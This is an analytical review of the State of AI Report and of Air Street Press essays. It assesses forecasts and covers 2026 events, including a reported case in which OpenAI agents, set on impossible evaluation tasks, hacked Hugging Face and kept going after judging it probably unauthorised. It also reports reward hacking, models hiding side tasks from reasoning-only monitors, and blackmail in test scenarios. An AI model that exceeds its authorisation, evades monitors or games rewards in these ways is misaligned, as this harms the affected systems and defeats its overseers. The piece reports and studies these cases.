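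Benaich attributed the attack to the agents having received "accidentally impossible tasks", and said that a badly specified goal can do harm far beyond the original task once agents can reach real systems. There is good evidence that the tasks contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. But they are only part of the explanation, because OpenAI also found that some models had earned rewards during training after getting around the limits of their environment. This probably taught them to do it again, and better test questions would not undo that. Some agents continued the attack after noting in their reasoning that it was probably unauthorised.

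People at OpenAI also missed several chances to stop it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), one team saw an agent using the message board in late May. A security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on duty let the evaluation continue. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. It discovered on 20 July that its agents were responsible, and said so publicly a day later.

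Benaich drew a second lesson, about defence. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked its requests because the evidence contained attack code. It then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the company ran the model on its own hardware, so the stolen passwords in the logs never left its systems. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. This is a better argument for open-weight models than most of those Air Street made against SB 1047, because it rests on a real case. Benaich also acknowledged that the same models are available to attackers.

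### Misuse, training and the argument over slowing down

People also misused AI deliberately. Benaich cited a September report in which Anthropic described malware, surveillance and weapons work done with Claude. A group in northern Yemen had used several copies of Claude as a software team to develop guidance software, and had test-fired a guided rocket. Anthropic said the test appeared to have failed and that it had found no evidence of a working weapon in the field.

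Benaich also reported OpenAI tests in which a new model could hide harmful side tasks from monitors that read only its reasoning, but rarely from monitors that also saw its actions.

The most hopeful result in the section came from Anthropic, which trained a model on documents explaining its constitution, the text that sets out how Claude should behave, and on stories illustrating the values in it. In fictional test scenarios, the model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. Benaich thought that explaining the reasons for a rule might help a model apply it in new situations. But a model that still blackmails someone in almost a fifth of the tests is not safe, and he noted that the gain might not carry over to ordinary use.

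After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training. Anthropic also described pauses and rollbacks, which differed in scope and in the conditions for restarting. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and employees of several labs then called for slower progress and international coordination. Lab leaders disagreed about outside evaluation and about how much each lab should decide for itself. Policy proposals had begun to treat research on new capabilities separately from serving existing customers. Benaich did not take a side, but he listed what any agreement would have to settle: who can order a pause, what allows work to restart, and how anyone checks compliance.

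### The claims of "Vibe shifts" after two years

In *Vibe shifts*, Air Street Press had attributed the calmer debate partly to the absence of expected dangers. The calm lasted well over a year. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) still described extinction as a subject that people had dropped.

Agents have carried out sophisticated attacks, contrary to the claim that they were too brittle to do so. The clearest evidence is the attack on Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the attackers gained administrator control over parts of Hugging Face's internal systems, and OpenAI found that its agents had later gained the same control over one of its own research clusters. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests and its monitoring was inadequate, so the attack is weaker evidence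 about the same models with their usual safeguards on. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release.

Biorisk is harder to judge. Benaich's 2026 launch letter describes malware, surveillance and weapons guidance but no biological attack, so "more hypothetical than real" still fits the public record. The Yemen case somewhat supports Air Street's view that physical work is the hard part, since the group got its software written but its rocket still seems to have failed. One rocket is weak evidence, however, and the biorisk claim still stands mainly because there is little new public evidence either way.

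Air Street had also called misinformation "peripheral" and overhyped. The Guardian's *‘Deepfakes spreading and more AI companions’* (2026), summarising an international safety report, noted that AI-generated content had become "harder to distinguish from real content". The fakes have certainly improved, but this shows very little about whether they change votes, which Air Street doubted, so its claim about elections still stands.

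Air Street's forecasts were least successful on federal AI policy. It expected the new administration to be "unlikely to be overly-concerned with safety" and senior Republicans to want only narrow regulation. In June 2026 the government forced a company to withdraw its best models over a security fear, and by October a White House executive order had mentioned superintelligence. Air Street was right that this administration would not pursue anything like SB 1047, but it did not foresee that officials would instead use export controls, which act faster and need no new law.

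Loss of control, which the essay had barely touched, now had an example too. It was limited, because the agents were chasing a test score and OpenAI could stop the tests once it understood what was happening. Even so, hundreds of agents did something nobody had asked for, without the knowledge of the company responsible. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes following the arguments about extinction for years without quite believing them, until the incident changed this.

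### Renting intelligence

In *‘Sovereign AI’ is political branding*, published in June 2025, Benaich (2025) criticised the United Arab Emirates for spending $20 billion on a supposedly sovereign project that ran entirely on American chips, software and infrastructure.

On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals, including those living in America, from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials acted on a claim, which Anthropic disputed, that users could bypass Fable's safeguards and access its cyber-attack capabilities. To comply, Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. It announced on 1 July that access had been restored.

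Air Street Press' *Europe cannot rent its way to AI sovereignty*, which Benaich wrote about a week after the order, argues that Europe rents its AI from a supplier that can cut it off. A hospital that reads scans with an American model, or a bank that screens for fraud with one, could lose access through a decision in Washington. He thought the dependence would get worse because AI is beginning to improve itself and whoever is ahead will pull further ahead each month. Europe can't match American spending, so he set a lower goal: "not parity, it is leverage". A European model need only be good enough to make a cutoff survivable. He wanted governments to become demanding early customers for such models, companies to own the models and computers that matter most to them, and universities to stop taking so much from their spinouts.

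The June order makes the basic point hard to deny, but two parts of the argument conflict. If the leaders' advantage compounds every month, a model that is good enough this year will be a weak substitute in three years and provide less leverage. Benaich seems to have recognized this, as he wrote in October that a credible alternative needs sustained spending on successive generations of models, which costs much more than building one.

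The essay also doesn't discuss who makes the chips. At a Fortune event that June, Timothée Lacroix of Mistral was asked about European alternatives and answered that "there is no equivalent in Europe" (Gerut, 2026, *‘Getting control where we can’*). Part of Benaich's 2025 objection to the Emirates' project would therefore also apply to a European model on NVIDIA hardware. Such a model would still be safer than a rented one, because chips already installed keep working after an export ban, while access to a rented model can end the same day. Open-weight models have a similar advantage. Benaich dismissed the Chinese ones in June as a "thornier" dependency, but a month later Hugging Face relied on one because no American company could refuse Hugging Face access to it.

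Benaich treats Britain mostly as part of Europe when he discusses computing power, and the gap with the United States is very large. He wrote in June that xAI's Colossus site in Memphis ran more than half a million chips. His own index supports a figure of about 450,000 at that date, counting both Colossus clusters, and far more by September. Isambard-AI in Bristol, which Air Street includes among Europe's serious machines, has 5,448. Companies have announced another 14,000 newer chips for the UK, and Al Habtoor Research Centre's *European Tech Sovereignty* notes that the government has given its Sovereign AI Unit £500 million, roughly a thousandth of what the four American cloud companies plan to spend in 2026.

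Benaich argued that Britain and the rest of Europe could bargain with land that has a power supply, and with data centres built on it, because American companies are short of both. He made this conditional on lower energy prices and easier planning permission.

### Defence

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon raised the same question of who controls a model. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In the 2026 launch letter, Benaich presents the dispute as a contest over who sets the boundaries and does not say who should win.

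His investments are less neutral. Air Street Press' *2025 Year in Review* describes Delian Alliance Industries as making systems that "autonomously sense and strike across land, air, and sea", and another holding, Polar Mist, as building unmanned vessels for missions that include strikes. Both are European, which fits his case for sovereignty, because a European defence ministry using Claude would have to accept Anthropic's limits as well as Washington's export rules. But buying from Delian only changes who decides how much a weapon may do by itself. Anthropic had at least stated its limits, while Benaich gives none of his own in either the letter or the review.

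## How well the yearly predictions and the report itself hold up

Benaich, with Hogarth until 2022, has published 78 predictions in the State of AI Report since 2018. Later editions have graded 69, and the nine from October 2026 are still open. Each forecast should name an event, a threshold and a deadline about a year away. The next edition grades it as a hit, a partial or a miss and gives a one-line reason. A partial means the forecast had the right direction but failed a specific condition, for example because a deal was too small or a different company made it.

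Air Street audits its own record in State of AI Report (2026) and counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. Hits make up 48% of the 69 predictions, or 57% if each partial counts as half a hit.

| Edition | Graded | Hits | Partials | Misses | Hits only | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% | 44% |
| 2019 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 2020 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 63% | 69% |
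| 2021 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 2022 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 56% | 61% |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2024 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2025 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |

The 2025 set was easily the worst for full hits, but it comes out just ahead of 2018 if partial hits get half credit. Several of its forecasts combined two conditions. One required a major retailer to make more than 5% of its online sales through AI agents and advertising spending on agents to reach $5 billion. Benaich graded it on both conditions, which is stricter than giving credit for the general theme.

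Air Street also sorted the forecasts from 2018 to 2024 by topic. With half credit, it scored 75% on industry, 63% on research, 44% on hardware and 38% on both geopolitics and investment. It concluded that it predicts technologists better than it predicts dealmakers and governments. The evidence for this is weak because geopolitics and investment had only four forecasts each, so turning one miss into a hit would raise either score by 25 points. Also, policy forecasts, which are mostly about governments, scored 67%.

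### Two good calls and two bad ones

In October 2020 Hogarth and Benaich predicted that NVIDIA would not complete its purchase of Arm, a British chip designer. A year later they graded the prediction as correct because the deal had not closed and regulators were investigating it. This was premature, because large mergers often take more than a year to clear regulators and the deal could still have gone through. The prediction proved right in February 2022, when NVIDIA and Arm's owner, SoftBank, gave up on the deal, citing regulatory challenges.

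Four years later Benaich predicted that an open-source model would beat OpenAI's o1, then only weeks old, on a range of reasoning tests. About three months afterwards, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1 and reported that it beat o1 on two sets of maths problems, AIME 2024 and MATH-500, and on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software faults. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* calls this the hardest of the successful forecasts. In *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considered it an easy prediction as worded.

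Benaich's most instructive wrong prediction was about investing, his own field. In 2024 he predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off because companies would struggle to find customers. Investment instead rose from $1.4 billion to about $3 billion in 2025. One company, Figure, raised more than $1 billion at a valuation of $39 billion, fifteen times its valuation nineteen months earlier. In State of AI Report's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids*, Air Street explains that it had treated whether the robots would sell and whether investors would keep funding them as one question. The doubts about sales may still prove right.

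Benaich also expected strong research from Apple to speed up AI that runs on personal devices. Such AI did spread, but Apple's research had little to do with it, an outcome Air Street calls "right trend, wrong protagonist". Apple ended up paying Google about $1 billion a year for Gemini.

Air Street thinks its misses have more to do with timing than direction. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China, which didn't happen in 2019 but had happened by 2022. The 2021 report predicted that Anthropic would establish itself as a third pole of research, and in 2026 Benaich described a three-lab race that included Anthropic. But almost any forecast that a trend will continue comes true eventually if it has no deadline. Air Street accepts this and still counts such predictions as misses.

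### Checking the grades

Benaich grades his own forecasts, but he publishes the evidence for each grade in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), so readers can compare the evidence with the forecast's wording. Most of the forecasts he counts as correct hold up, but seven look generously graded.

Two of the predictions are from 2021. One required a small image-recognition model to match the record accuracy of 90.88% with a tenth of the record holder's 2.44 billion parameters. Google's MaxViT reached 89.53% with 475 million, about a fifth as many, so it missed both targets. The other required AI agents to surpass people in large and rich games by learning from transformer-based world models, which are learned simulations of an environment. The evidence is that two systems "make progress in this direction", which falls short of the prediction.

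In 2023 Benaich predicted that an AI-generated song would enter the top ten of the Billboard Hot 100 or Spotify's Top Hits 2024. The scorecard cites *Heart on My Sleeve* as a song that "already did this", but that song came out six months before the prediction. It also cites a song that reached number 27 in Germany, whose chart was not one of the two he had named.

In the same edition, Benaich predicted that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for inference, the running of trained models. The 2024 deck broadened this to "acquires or builds", and the scorecard now shows the broader version with a note about the change, although Air Street claims on its accuracy page that the original wording "is never edited after publication". The evidence is weak even for the new wording. It includes no acquisition, just reports that Sam Altman was raising huge sums and that cloud companies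 were designing their own chips.

The 2018 deck predicted that a major research institution would stop publishing key work because of geopolitical concerns. The grade for this prediction cites the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small alignment non-profit that had begun keeping its research private by default, and OpenAI, which had held back the full version of its language model GPT-2. But they withheld work because they were worried about dangerous AI and misuse, and did not cite rivalry between states as a reason.

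The remaining two depend on definitions. In 2020, Hogarth and Benaich predicted the first model with 10 trillion parameters, and a year later they cited Microsoft's demonstration of training at up to 32 trillion. The prediction was correct if a demonstration of training software counts as a model. In 2022 they predicted that investors would put more than $100 million into "dedicated AI Alignment organisations". The scorecard cites up to $4 billion that Anthropic raised in September 2023, while *The Calls We Got Right* cites the $450 million it raised that May. Anthropic sells AI models, so the grade depends on whether it counts as a dedicated alignment organisation. Hogarth and Benaich had already counted its funding as safety money in the 2022 deck, so the grade is at least consistent.

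If all seven were counted as misses, the strict rate would fall to 26 out of 69, or 38%. If only the five with clearly insufficient evidence were counted as misses, it would be 28 out of 69, or 41%. The effect on the safety forecasts is larger, because two of the three up to 2024 were hits and both are among the seven.

The partial grades have problems too. Benaich gave one to the forecast that a generative AI media company would face an investigation over the 2024 American election, commenting "Not yet, but there's still time". Mowshowitz's review lists two forecasts from 2024 as graded "no", but the scorecard now shows them as partials. He may have counted partials as "no". If not, someone changed the grades later.

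He also quotes one of the 2025 forecasts differently, as "Trump issues an unconstitutional executive order to ban state AI legislation". The scorecard's version requires the Supreme Court to find the order unconstitutional, so if Air Street did change the wording, it made the forecast much harder to satisfy.

The grading seems to have become stricter, since all seven doubtful hits come from the editions of 2018 to 2023. Benaich claimed five hits for 2024, a score Mowshowitz thought was "tough but fair". Mowshowitz also quoted Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thought Benaich could have claimed seven or eight.

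### What a hit rate leaves out

None of the forecasts comes with a probability, so readers can't test their calibration or calculate a Brier score. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives many events a 70% chance should see about 70% of them happen. The Brier score, where lower is better, is the average squared difference between the probability given to each event and its outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

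Suppose two people forecast the same ten events and five of them happen. One gave every event a 50% chance, for a Brier score of 0.25. The other gave 90% to the five that happened and 10% to the rest, for a score of 0.01. The second forecaster knew far more, but a list of the ten events with ticks beside the five that happened would look the same for both.

Air Street answers that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of its forecasts are about unlikely events. It argues that predicting nothing unusual will happen "would score well and say nothing". That is true, but some of its own correct predictions are of this kind: that NVIDIA would not complete a merger, that challengers would not weaken NVIDIA's position, and that global AI governance would make limited progress. In 2019 the report predicted that no self-driving company would drive more than 15 million miles, and the leader,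 Waymo, drove 1.45 million.

Outsiders estimated how many predictions would come true in two of the yearly sets. Metaculus' *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020) collected estimates from 31 forecasters shortly after the 2020 report came out. Their median was four of the eight, and the authors later claimed five. The median implies an average chance of 50% per prediction, which does not suggest that the events were especially unlikely. Without the doubtful 10-trillion-parameter prediction, the authors' count would have matched the median.

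The 2025 predictions were harder. Mowshowitz called them "aggressive" and reported that GPT-5-Pro, an OpenAI model, gave him a probability for each one and estimated that 3.1 would be correct. If partly correct predictions count as failures, those probabilities have a Brier score of about 0.16. That is better than the 0.25 from assigning 50% to every prediction, but assigning 20% to every prediction would have scored just as well. Benaich's own forecasts can't be compared this way.

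Benaich's scorecard gives a near miss and a wild one the same grade. It graded the 2021 forecast that the chip-equipment maker ASML would reach a market value of $500 billion simply as a miss, although ASML was worth only about $165 billion at the time. A survey reviewed by Epoch AI shows how far off its forecasts were, because its 421 participants predicted AI progress during 2025 with quantities and probabilities. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, and the figure was $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats to high, which it did.

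### The data-centre forecast after the elections

Benaich predicted in 2025 that opposition to data centres would spread quickly across America and sway "certain midterm/gubernatorial elections in 2026". In October 2026 he graded the prediction as partial because the elections were still a month away.

The backlash against data centres clearly arrived. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counted 47 local ballot measures on data centres. The side favouring restrictions won 46 of them and about 73% of all the votes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported exit polls in which big majorities opposed a data centre in their own community.

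It is less certain that opposition to data centres swayed any midterm or governor's race. *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported more than $380 million of television advertising that mentioned data centres. Of 34 winning candidates for governor, 32 supported stronger regulation. In Wisconsin, David Crowley dropped his opposition to a moratorium under pressure from his Republican opponent, and won. Clayton Tucker, the new agriculture commissioner in Texas, said his pledge to fight data centres was critical to his victory.

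According to the same story, data centres were not a top issue for most voters, but Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reported that a majority told exit pollsters they were. The pollsters may have asked different questions. Lundry thought voters cared mainly about their bills. Garofalo's *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* (2026) listed high prices, the war in Iran and the usual swing against the president's party as reasons to expect a Democratic win even without the data centre issue.

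Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, pointed to a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's second congressional district. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), four survey researchers suggested that the backlash and the Democratic sweep were related. Their August survey found that 65% of Americans, including 52% of Republicans, opposed local data center construction, but it can't show how many people changed their vote.

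State of AI Report's *AI Infrastructure Is Becoming Local Politics* set out Air Street's test before the elections. Air Street would accept a campaign advert, debate, poll, candidate platform or later analysis showing that a project had "materially shaped" a race. Crowley's change of platform probably meets that test. But shaping a campaign is easier than swaying an election, and nobody has yet shown that a governor or member of Congress won because of data centres. Scoring the prediction as a hit is defensible under Air Street's test, but a partial fits the prediction's original wording better. Upgrading it from a partial to a hit would raise the overall strict rate only from 48% to 49%.

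### Nine forecasts for 2027

The forecasts in the 2026 edition are:

- Visa or Mastercard introduces a dispute rule that assigns liability for purchases by AI agents.
- An American state requires businesses to accept cancellations and claims from consumers' agents.
- An American regulator or exchange attributes an abnormal share-price move to similar orders from retail investors' agents.
- After a month of working for customers, an agent fails half as often on new tasks, although its model is still the same.
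- An autonomous AI team sets its own agenda and beats human-led model research, given equal time and computing power.
- An AI-led cyberattack steals the complete weights (the trained parameters) of a closed frontier model from a leading lab.
- A deployed agent copies itself outside its environment and keeps operating after its original instance is shut down.
- American labs officially launch frontier products for cyber-defence.
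- "AGI 2027."

The first three predictions will be easy to check from public documents. The two about agents' learning and research can be checked only if someone runs a fair comparison and publishes it, and Benaich has not said which tasks or whose research would count.

The forecast about stolen weights specifies what the attacker must take, but a lab might not notice a theft or might keep it quiet, and people could disagree about what counts as "AI-led". The self-copying forecast covers "deployed" agents, which seems to exclude an agent that escapes during a laboratory test, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face. The 2022 safety forecasts were about funding and a politician's support for regulation, while Benaich now predicts AI-led theft and agents that survive an attempt to turn them off.

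The cyber-defence forecast is much safer, and Benaich wrote of it, "I don't see any other way around this." But it will count as much as the forecast that a frontier model will be stolen.

"AGI 2027" breaks Air Street's own rules. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, but definitions vary widely. The forecast names no event or threshold, so Benaich could grade it almost however he likes next October. PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a summary for Korean developers, still put it in the headline.

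### The report as a source

Air Street describes the State of AI Report as the most widely read and trusted independent annual report on AI. The report's *About The State of AI* lists 17 citations, including seven in the Financial Times, three in Fortune and others in The Economist, Bloomberg and MIT Technology Review. Harvard's Belfer Center is the only research institute on the list. These citations are good evidence that journalists use the report, but they don't show that journalists checked its figures.

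Reviewers have generally liked the report. *The Year AI Went Industrial* (2025), from the education company DeepLearning.AI, praised the 2025 edition for its detail and its consistent perspective from year to year, but called the new predictions mostly "matters of course", including the retailer forecast. Benaich later graded that forecast a miss, and only two of the ten predictions were hits, so Mowshowitz was more accurate in calling them "aggressive".

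Mowshowitz called the reports "consistently solid" but disagreed with several judgements. He thought Benaich blamed the Trump administration too much for safety failures that were the labs' own decisions, and was unfair to Britain's AI Security Institute. He also objected to using LMArena, which ranks models by which answers users prefer, to show which lab was ahead. A year later Benaich used the same site's web development leaderboard as evidence that a Chinese lab had overtaken the Americans. That grading fits the wording of the forecast, which had named LMArena as an example.

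The closest comparison is Stanford's AI Index, also in its ninth edition. *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), gives its mission as providing "unbiased, rigorously vetted, broadly sourced data". It has nine chapters, on subjects including education, medicine and public opinion, and the underlying data is public. Many of its charts follow one measure over several years, such as the number of reported AI incidents from 2012 to 2025, which reached a record 362 in the final year.

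Benaich covers what interested him that year, so his report is better for learning what an informed investor considers important, while the AI Index is better for measuring a trend. His October edition can also cover events from the same summer. The AI Index has no equivalent of his graded forecasts.

UNU's *What the 2026 Stanford AI Index Report Tells Us* explains that a committee of academics and industry experts produces the AI Index. Benaich, by contrast, makes the final decisions on his own report. But a committee can have interests too. For example, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists Jack Clark of Anthropic as a committee member, and Clark reviewed the 2020 State of AI deck when he worked at OpenAI.

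On the report's reference page, Air Street says the report is independent because no AI vendor or lab sponsors it. But Benaich owns shares in companies he covers, and he gains if readers think well of them. In the 2026 launch letter, he names Wayve, Odyssey, Sereact and Black Forest Labs as his investments while arguing that robotics is close to a breakthrough. He then describes three new systems, including one from Wayve and one from Odyssey. The Odyssey results come from the company's own experiments. He also identifies Profluent as a portfolio company when he discusses protein design, but a few lines later he mentions Enveda's drug without saying he is an investor.

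These disclosures let a reader discount Benaich's enthusiasm for Wayve, but they don't show which competitors he might have chosen instead.

The scorecard has the same problem. One of the two hits for 2025 was the forecast that "a major AI lab" would return to open-sourcing frontier models to win over the American administration. The entry first cites Poolside's release of the weights of two models, but does not mention that Poolside is one of Air Street's main holdings. Mowshowitz had written that he would count at most five labs as major. The entry also cites a model from NVIDIA and a promise from Reflection, but offers little evidence that any of the three companies acted to please the administration. On a strict reading this is an eighth doubtful hit, and without it the 2025 set has one hit in ten.
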